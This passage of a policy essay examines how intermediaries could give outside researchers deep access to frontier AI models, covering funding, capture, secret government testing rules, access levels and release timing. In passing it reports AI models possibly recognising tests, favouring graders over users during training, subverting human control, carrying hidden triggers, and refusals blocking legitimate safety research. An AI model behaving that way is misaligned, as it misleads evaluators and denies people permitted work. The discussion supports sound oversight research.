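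If a developer accepted, the next step would be to let researchers read the activations of a model still on sale. The deception study would be a suitable early project because the developer might dislike the result. If the developer renewed the arrangement after an unflattering paper, that would be strong evidence that an intermediary can work without compulsion, whereas a withdrawal would make the case for a legal duty much stronger.

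## Who pays, who decides and the risk of capture

A host that made such an offer would need money for several years, and whoever supplied it could influence which researchers the host admitted. Developers could do the same through their control of the models. Critics call this capture, meaning that an intermediary's decisions come to favour those who fund it or control its supply of models. Funders and developers seldom have to give an order for this to happen. If the host's staff expect a funder to dislike the university team's study of deception, they may reject the proposal as immature without the team ever learning the real reason.

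The pressure a funder can put on a host depends on its share of the host's budget and how easily it can leave. Suppose a host spends $10 million a year and its staff think an unflattering paper has a 10% chance of driving away the main funder. If that funder supplies 80% of the budget, the expected loss is $800,000 a year. If it supplies 20%, the expected loss is $200,000, which the staff might accept to publish a good paper.

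### Four sources of money

| Source | Who can stop it | What staff would hesitate to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual government budget | Legislators and the officials who manage the grant | Support research on subjects the government dislikes |
| Developers' in-kind contributions | Each company, usually at short notice | Admit the donors' critics or press for deeper access |
| Philanthropy | A few foundations, when their grants end | Take on subjects outside the donors' interests |
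| Compulsory levy on developers | Legislators and courts | Make decisions that invite a lawsuit |

NAIRR shows how far annual government budgets can fall short of a plan. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, with the federal government as the main sponsor. When the pilot began in January 2024, Axios reported that NSF was already short of money and that Congress was reluctant to spend more. The final budget agreement for the 2026 fiscal year gave NAIRR $30 million, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science organisations. That is about 7% of the plan's yearly average.

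| Item | Task Force plan | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for NAIRR | About $433 million a year | $30 million for the fiscal year |
| Computers, data and software | $750 million every two years | Mostly agencies' existing machines and companies' donations |
| Organisation that runs NAIRR | $55–65 million a year | Up to $7 million a year |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | Left to NSF's discretion |

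The comparison understates public support, because agencies also lend time on supercomputers they already pay for. NSF has separately announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs. Even so, the shortfall gave donated resources a larger role than the Task Force intended.

NSF's budget has been unpredictable. For 2026 the president asked Congress to cut it from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion, and Congress approved $8.75 billion. For 2027 the president asked for $3.96 billion, while the House bill would provide $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). An intermediary that depends on NSF can't confidently promise researchers a three-year project while the agency faces a possible cut of more than half every year.

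AI did better than most subjects in these requests. The 2026 request included $655 million for AI, slightly more than in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). But it would have cut the directorate for computer science, which houses NAIRR's programme office, from $989 million to $346 million. An intermediary's staff could reasonably conclude that their budget depended on describing their work in the government's preferred terms.

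Some researchers have already lost funding because of what they study. From April 2025 NSF cancelled many grants after the Department of Government Efficiency, an office charged with cutting federal spending, judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026), the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes. In its 2026 agreement, Congress tried to limit such targeting by telling NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, but this protects whole fields, not individual projects.

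Developers' contributions can arrive faster than public money. According to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, the company's pledge covered two years, so it averaged half as much a year as Congress gave NAIRR for 2026. But a company chooses which product to donate and can stop at any time, as the pause in three companies' cloud services for the pilot shows. An intermediary that can't afford to replace a donated service has a reason not to annoy the donor.

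Philanthropy can support a large organisation. In six months of 2026, METR's donors committed twice what NSF plans to pay NAIRR's operations center over five years. Developers cannot end those grants. But foundations have their own priorities, and one concerned mainly with human extinction may have little interest in funding a study of biased medical advice. Donors who made their fortunes in technology may also own shares in the companies under study. Funding from several foundations with different interests would be safer than funding from one.

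A compulsory levy is the only one of the four that a developer can't withdraw in protest. At Koivula and Tlaie's proposed rate, a levy on AI capital spending would raise $50 million to $250 million a year from five large companies. Their fund is voluntary, so companies could leave unless a legislature made it compulsory. Companies could still challenge a compulsory levy in court. The EU charges very large online platforms a supervision fee under the Digital Services Act, and in September 2025 Meta and TikTok won a ruling that the European Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set how the fee is calculated.

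A levy on capital spending would also give the intermediary an incentive to favor investment in AI, because its income would grow with that investment. If its researchers' findings led companies to invest less, its budget would fall. The legislature could avoid this by setting a fixed fee per company and adjusting it for inflation.

### Whether public infrastructure strengthens the largest companies

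The main criticism of NAIRR from the left came in 2021, before it existed, in a joint response to the Task Force from AI Now and Data & Society, two research institutes that study technology's effects on society. They argued that a national resource would probably run on services from the same few companies that already dominated AI. They said the government would then be paying those companies and training a generation of researchers on their products, while describing the result as democratisation. They also doubted that more research that needs enormous computing power was a public good in itself.

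In "The Steep Cost of Capture" (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who had worked at Google, argued more broadly that AI's advances since about 2012 came less from new ideas than from the data and computing power that a few companies had accumulated. University researchers who wanted to do prominent work therefore needed those companies' resources, jobs or grants, and the companies could influence which questions seemed worth asking. Whittaker compared this to the US military's influence over universities during the Cold War, when scientists formally kept their academic freedom but pursued the work that was funded. On this view, a national resource would extend the dependence to universities that had so far escaped it.

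More recent figures suggest that academics still depend heavily on industry. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hatheway argues that the academics who remain rely on corporate partnerships for computing, "which shapes what questions get asked".

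Defenders reply that refusing companies' help would leave researchers with fewer resources. NSF says NAIRR fills a gap that neither government nor the private sector can fill alone. The Task Force tried to keep companies from controlling NAIRR. Under its plan, federal agencies would set NAIRR's direction and a non-governmental body would run it. Companies could sell or donate services, help pay for operations and advise on technical matters. NAIRR also offers the independent review that companies' own programmes lack.

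NAIRR's record gives each side some support. The critics' prediction that public money would flow to large cloud companies has mostly not come true in the pilot, because the companies donated their services. NSF also drew on many publicly funded machines, including Delta, Frontera and the Department of Energy's Summit, and agencies supported more of the pilot's projects than companies did. But the pilot wasn't a full test of that prediction. The Task Force expected to buy some commercial cloud services, and if Congress had provided the whole $2.25 billion the Task Force wanted for computers, data and software, some of that money would presumably have gone to the largest providers.

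The dependence Whittaker described is easier to see. NVIDIA donated cloud computing and also made many of the chips in the public machines, so researchers who avoided its donations still used its products. No company had offered the access that the deception team needed for its probe experiment on a closed model, so the pilot also never had to reject that experiment.

The pilot has supported some research that the industry might not welcome, such as the Louisiana team's study of weaknesses in AI coding assistants. That team used computing time and didn't need a developer's permission. None of NSF's reports on the pilot describes a company blocking a project. This is weak evidence, though, because researchers who expect a refusal may not apply.

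The critics' remedy works less well for closed models. A public programme can replace a company's cloud with its own computers, as Switzerland and the UK have done, but it can't build its own copy of Claude. An intermediary for closed models will therefore depend on large companies however it raises its money. It can reduce the harm from this dependence by fixing the terms of access in advance, so that a company can't change them in response to a particular study.

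### Changes of purpose at the government institutes

Governments can also redirect an intermediary. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new center's tasks included assessing rival countries' AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

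The change had already affected outside researchers in the United States. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions for scientists working with the American institute no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. Any researcher who had joined to test models for unfair treatment of some groups was now working with an institute that had dropped the subject.

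This isn't necessarily capture, because elected governments are entitled to set priorities for their agencies, and both governments announced the new names and tasks openly. Voters can therefore object to the changes, which they couldn't do if an institute privately rejected a team because its likely findings would embarrass a minister. But an open change of remit still harms researchers if the institute is their only route to a model. The deception study would probably fit either institute's new purpose if the team presented it as research on fraud or sabotage, but a study of whether a model gives worse advice to speakers of a minority language probably would not.

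CAISI is open to pressure from companies as well. Hatheway notes that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government and tests models under voluntary agreements, and concludes that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence. The argument is about incentives, since an institute that needs a developer's consent to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the previous one. Hatheway doesn't describe a case in which companies persuaded CAISI to change a test result.

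### The secret rules for trusted partners

The administration's early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409 has drawn criticism from organisations that agree on little else. Officials finished its framework at the start of August 2026 but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. Companies had proposed edits to a draft, but attendees could not photograph or scan the final version when officials presented it at a meeting. A month later, Axios reported that they were essentially working from memory.

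Most public information about the framework comes from leaks. People at the briefings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and excludes open models, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was also unknown. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, said it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

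Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu criticises the scheme's structure as well as its secrecy. The director of the NSA helps set the standard and also judges by it. No outside expert checks whether the test measures what it should, so an error would affect every decision that relied on the test. Trusted-partner status has no published criteria, so nobody can tell whether an organisation deserves it.

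Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to reassure the public. If the government approves a model, people may suspect cronyism or a careless test. If it blocks one, as it did Anthropic's in June, they may suspect a political motive. Because the testing is secret, even an honest official cannot disprove either suspicion.

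The government has better reasons for some of this secrecy than for the rest. The executive order classified the process of testing models' hacking abilities and the threshold that makes a model "covered". An attacker who knew the tests might learn which techniques worked, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Spies could also use a public list of partners to choose whom to attack, and some evaluators give the same reason for hiding their access. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

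These reasons don't cover the whole framework, which the order didn't classify. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said of unclassified material that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was claiming discretion over what to release and gave no security reason. Rules about who may apply, what safeguards an applicant needs and how long a decision takes would be of little use to an attacker. The US government already publishes its guidelines for granting security clearances, and people can appeal a refusal, although their files remain private.

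### What each remedy prevents

Published criteria make it harder for staff to admit friends and exclude critics, because a rejected team can compare its application with the criteria. Vague criteria don't help, since a phrase such as "suitable standing" would let staff reject almost anyone. The criteria should name things that an applicant can prove, such as a security audit or a research record. Written reasons for each refusal would show whether staff had followed the criteria.

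Separating the people who set a standard from those who apply it prevents a body from hiding faults in its own test. Under Liu's proposal for outside assessors, security-cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federally funded research centres that Liu has in mind, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, have secure buildings and take no money from developers, because their agreements with government restrict outside work. They are independent of the industry but not of the state, since they hold contracts with the agencies whose work they would check. The extra step would also take time, though Liu considers the delay manageable.

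A board with seats for researchers, security specialists, civil society and developers prevents any one group from making every decision. If developers held only a minority of seats, the board could overrule a manager who favoured a donor. But this safeguard is weak if members can easily be removed. In spring 2026, FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from a federation of behavioural science associations, noted the recent removal of the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies. A government would find it harder to dismiss members appointed by outside scientific bodies.

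Multi-year funding stops a funder from punishing an intermediary for an unwelcome paper at the next budget, but only if the intermediary already has the money. Congress authorised up to $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2026, then provided less than half of that. The Congressional Research Service reports that the president cancelled $234 million that Congress had already given NSF for building research facilities in 2025, on the grounds that it wasn't for a genuine emergency.

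An appeal can overturn an unjustified refusal, but only if the people who hear it took no part in the first decision. Guaranteed publication protects work that an intermediary has already approved. A developer or official could ask for a secret to be removed within a fixed period, such as the 30 business days that the EU's code of practice usually allows, but could not block the paper after that. The guarantee also protects the intermediary's staff, who can tell an angry funder that they have no power to stop a paper.

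### NAIRR's operations center as an example

NAIRR's new operations center is a useful place to try these remedies, because NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) sets out the center's terms in detail. Suppose NSF asked the center to arrange access to the internals of closed models, and the deception team applied.

| Remedy | Present terms | What the center would need |
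|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The pilot publishes rules for ordinary proposals | Separate rules for deep access, with written reasons for refusals |
| Mixed board | Users elect a board that gives feedback; companies have their own forum | One board with votes, on which developers are a minority |
| Multi-year funds | Up to $35 million over five years, if NSF's priorities and budget allow | A reserve that officials can't withdraw |
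| Appeals | No duty to settle disputes between researchers and providers | A small panel outside the center |
| Guaranteed publication | The pilot publishes project summaries, not a right to publish results | A clause in each developer's agreement |
| Separate setter and judge | NSF sets the goals and reviews performance; a separate evaluator is optional | An evaluator that reports to Congress and the public |

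The center currently depends on NSF for its operating money and would depend on developers for closed models. A company that disliked the deception paper could withdraw its model from the programme, leaving the center with nothing to offer the next applicant. NSF officials could decide that research on deception was no longer a NAIRR priority, and the award's terms would allow them to reduce the center's funding on that basis. They will review its performance after two years.

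Under published criteria, the center could not reject the team's first proposal without saying which requirement the team had missed. If it called the method unproven, the team could show the appeal panel its results on open models. If the real reason was a developer's discomfort, the center's staff would have to defend a weak scientific objection to panel members who had no relationship with the developer.

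Suppose instead that the center approves the study, and the team finds that the model's activations contradict its answers to questions about its own mistakes. The developer gets 30 business days to fix the fault and mark any secrets, and then the team publishes. The developer would have agreed to a minimum term, say two years, so it couldn't withdraw the model right after publication. It could still decline to renew, but the board would have to publish that decision, so people could see if developers tended to leave after critical papers.

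Written reasons and a publication clause would cost very little, since they need only a lawyer and some staff time, and a panel that met a few times a year would also be cheap. An outside evaluator would cost more. The Task Force's $5 million a year for evaluation would equal more than two thirds of the center's annual budget, so NSF would probably have to pay for something smaller.

Secure funding would cost the most. A reserve of $7 million would keep the center open for a year after a sudden cut, long enough to look for other funders. An endowment that spent 4% of its value annually would need $175 million to provide $7 million every year indefinitely, nearly six times what Congress gave NAIRR in 2026. A Senate bill listed on Congress Docket would make NAIRR harder to abolish by establishing it in law, but legislators would still have to fund it. Philanthropists could contribute to the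 reserve, and a levy could later replace part of NSF's grant, so that neither officials nor donors supplied most of the money.

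## Is brokered access deep enough and fast enough for research?

Even if NAIRR's operations center had secure funding and an appeals panel, the university team studying deception could still fail for practical reasons. It needs to read and change a model's activations before people stop using the model.

### What outside evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues examined public reports on outside tests of frontier models and found that evaluators were short of access, information and time. Evaluators could usually send prompts and read answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, but couldn't see its internals. Developers told them little about how they had trained and tested the model, and evaluators often couldn't verify what they were told. Evaluators also had days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's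 Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators with three weeks or less rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious faults. Missing information also makes results hard to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues think the developer's full test records could help outsiders tell whether a model is honest or only behaves well when tested.

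More of one kind of access doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a hidden trigger is very hard to find by prompting, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. Deeper access can save some time, though, since output probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs.

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

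| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, copies from different stages of training, a version that rarely refuses | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, responses of the safety filters | Methods behind the internal tests, settings used in the product | At least 20 business days |
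| 3 | Full activations, training with a custom objective, the safety filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues read Level 1 as the minimum under the EU code and Level 2 as the state of the art, which they consider clearly feasible for developers. Many evaluations are too short to meet Level 1. METR, for example, had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half the minimum. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so some evaluators may get more access than they report.

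The levels describe tests for dangerous abilities, so they fit open-ended research only roughly, but they are still useful for comparing intermediaries. The deception team needs Level 3 because the Level 2 list does not include activations.

| Intermediary | Models | Access to the model | How long an outside researcher waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Older open models | Level 3 | Registration only |
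| Public supercomputers in the UK and EU | Open models, including recent ones | Level 3 | About one month in the UK, up to about three in the EU |
| NAIRR computing time | Open models, including recent ones | Level 3 | Usually six to eleven weeks, plus set-up |
| NAIRR donated credits | Closed models on sale | Below Level 1 | Usually six to eleven weeks, plus set-up |
| Government institutes | Closed models, some unreleased | Level 1 and parts of Level 2, for their own staff | No general way to apply |
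| Google's enclave trial | One small closed model | Below Level 1 | By negotiation |

No working intermediary gives outside researchers the activations of a closed model, even a retired one, or a closed model with its safeguards removed for research. The closest substitute is running a strong open-weight model, such as GLM-5.3, on a public supercomputer. Researchers then have the weights but little of the information that Level 3 would include, since few developers publish their training data as Apertus's developers do.

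Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But companies had already offered fine-tuning and output probabilities in various forms. A clearinghouse could therefore start by requesting Level 2 access, since developers would have to provide little that is new.

A developer's direct arrangement may reach Level 3 first. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, would assess its systems on site. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, more than four times the code's 20 business days. They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.

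OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

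The public knows about the dispute partly because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work. An intermediary would need the same right, as well as a written list of the model versions and internals that each project covers.

### The NAIRR calendar and the release calendar

According to NAIRR Pilot, reviewers typically decide requests submitted by the 15th of a month by the end of the following month. If the deception team applied on 15 January 2027, it would have an answer by 28 February, 44 days later. If it applied a day later, it would join the next round and could wait until 31 March, which is 74 days. A team that applied on a random day in that round would wait 59 days on average.

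Dahan and colleagues call the 15th a soft deadline, so missing it by a day may not always cause a month's delay, though their three-month limit allows longer waits than these.

The strongest models now change about every 75 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. It released two smaller models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, in between (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, followed by Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average gap of about 76 days.

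Suppose the team had applied for credits on the day GPT-6 Astra came out. NAIRR would have answered by 31 October, and after one to three weeks of set-up the team would have sent its first prompt between 7 and 21 November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the team would have had the newest model for at most ten days, and could have started as late as four days after the replacement's release.

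Delays in access do less harm to some research, such as studies of how models hide information, than to checks of a company's claims about its current product. Developers usually keep selling a model for a while after they replace it, and the findings of such studies don't become false when a new version appears.

Pre-deployment research can't work on this schedule. Forty-four days is about 30 business days, so a 20-business-day evaluation window would close before the committee had decided who could use it. Even NAIRR's start-up route, where applicants get an answer within two weeks, could take up half the window.

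A broker could avoid most of this delay by approving a team and a method instead of a particular model. NAIRR awards last up to 12 months, long enough for OpenAI to release four or five models at its recent pace. If the approval covered whichever model a developer was selling at the time, the team would wait once, then move to each new version as it came out. The developer would have to agree in advance, and deeper access would still need a technical check for each version. NAIRR's operations center could make this change as it takes over the pilot's functions.

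### The argument for equal access

Even a fast broker could leave researchers with worse access than the companies' own staff, a difference that Nardo (2026) calls a "model access gap" in *Third-party model access*. *Model access for third-parties* argues for closing the gap, on the premise that outside safety researchers will do much of their work with AI. Philanthropists could soon pay for billions of dollars of AI labour, Nardo argues, but the money will buy less if outsiders have weaker models than the companies whose risks they are trying to reduce. On this view, equal access could be worth more than a tenfold increase in the outside organisations' staff.

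Nardo predicts that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. The cost of that lag depends on how fast models improve. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up work at time t, and let d be the lag. Insiders then have an advantage of

U(t) / U(t − d)

If the speed-up from AI (U) doubles every year, a three-month lag gives insiders a constant advantage of about 1.19 times. The advantage grows only if the doubling gets faster, as Nardo assumes, using figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI will accelerate AI research. In June 2028, the forecast speed-up in software research is 2.8 times, compared with roughly 2 times for AI that is three months older. In February 2029, it is 84 times compared with 9, so the insiders' advantage would rise from 1.4 times to about 9.

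These are forecasts, and small changes in the assumed growth rate would alter them greatly. Nardo also expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up less than software development.

Nardo lists five possible causes of a gap, in decreasing order of expected severity. The table shows what an intermediary could do about each.

| Cause | What an intermediary could do |
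|---|---|
| Non-release: a company never sells its best model | Nothing by itself; an institute could pass on access if the developer and government agreed |
| Delay: insiders get a model months earlier | Vet researchers before the model is ready, but not make the developer share it sooner |
| Safeguards: refusals block outsiders' work | Vet researchers so that the developer can safely switch some safeguards off |
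| Cost and usage limits | Pay, or negotiate a lower price and a higher limit |
| Tuning: insiders can train the model for their own tasks | Run researchers' training jobs on a host's copy or inside an enclave |

Since July, some evidence has gone against the pessimistic forecasts. Nardo saw perhaps a 10% chance that companies would stop selling each new generation of models to the general public. One commenter doubted even that, because companies need better models to keep their revenue growing. Both leading companies have since started selling stronger models to the general public. Nardo also expected prices to rise, but Anthropic announced a lower price in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a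 third of the cost.

Both new models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, running the deception team's 1,000 prompts 100 times each would cost about $1,360. A university could probably afford this without a broker, although long tasks with agents would cost far more.

Safeguards have hindered outside safety researchers more than Nardo expected. Nardo hadn't seen any complain that refusals were blocking them, but several did in the replies. One said cyber safeguards had been a "huge issue" for their team's work on control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted. Another, who works on long-term strategy, was blocked "reasonably often" while reviewing documents. But a third had put about two million tokens of interpretability work through Fable without a refusal, so refusals evidently vary with the subject and wording.

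The companies' remedy so far is to vet people by profession. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to anyone. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, but neither programme covers studies of deception. OpenAI has also tightened its cyber safeguards and says they may hinder some research on software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). An intermediary could fill this gap by vetting safety researchers. This is probably the easiest useful thing it could do, because it wouldn't have to ask for weights or activations.

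Tuning comes last on Nardo's list because the list is about using models to get work done. A commenter distinguished this from studying models, and rated access for study as comparably important. Researchers who study a model need to fine-tune it, see its internals and write the opening of its answer themselves. Tuning is therefore the most serious of the five causes for the deception team.

The same commenter argued that developers have a reason to cooperate. As companies grow, they will want internal systems that stay safe even if an employee is a spy, and a fine-tuning service built to do that would also be fairly safe to open to outsiders. If there were, say, one outsider for every five employees with access, the commenter thought the company could admit them without much added risk.

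An intermediary can also prepare for the wrong obstacle. Before 2026, Nardo would have guessed that developers would refuse outsiders mainly because of weak security. Then Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to organisations that run critical infrastructure, and in June the US government barred foreign nationals from that model's successor. Good security would not have helped a research institute meet either condition. A broker for American models therefore needs an agreement with the US government as well as with the developers, at least for the newest models.

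### Whether older open models are enough

The opposing view is that researchers don't need brokered access, because much safety science can be done on models that anyone can download. The FAR.AI team's deception probes give this view some support, because they work on a far larger open model than most researchers study. What a team learned by building probes on an 8-billion-weight model would still be useful on larger ones.

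Probes that detected made-up answers in a Llama model failed on Apertus, a model of the same size, until researchers corrected for Apertus's unusual activations. If a method can fail to transfer between two models this similar, a team can't assume it will work on a closed model many times larger.

Another problem for findings about behaviour is that some behaviours appear only in stronger models. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study an ability that large closed models had and open ones barely showed. Apollo's worry about Sonnet 4.5 is similar. If a model can recognise a test, results from an older model that can't may be a poor guide to its behaviour. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that, over a late stage of training, models can increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for. An outsider could look for the same trend in an open model only if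 its developer had published copies from that stage.

Older open models are enough for inventing and debugging methods and for studying how a behaviour forms during training, but not for showing that a particular closed model is honest. White-box findings from open models are the hardest to check against closed ones, because outsiders lack access to the closed models' internals.

A broker could run that comparison without giving anyone deep access. The deception team would first test its procedure on several open models of different sizes and publish the probes' accuracy. The developer of a closed model would then run the same code on its own servers. A probe trained on one model wouldn't transfer to another, because each model has its own activations. The code would therefore train a new probe on the same questions and return only its accuracy. If the accuracy figures for open and closed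 models were close over several releases, researchers could rely on open models with more confidence. If they diverged, the developer would have a specific reason to let someone investigate further.
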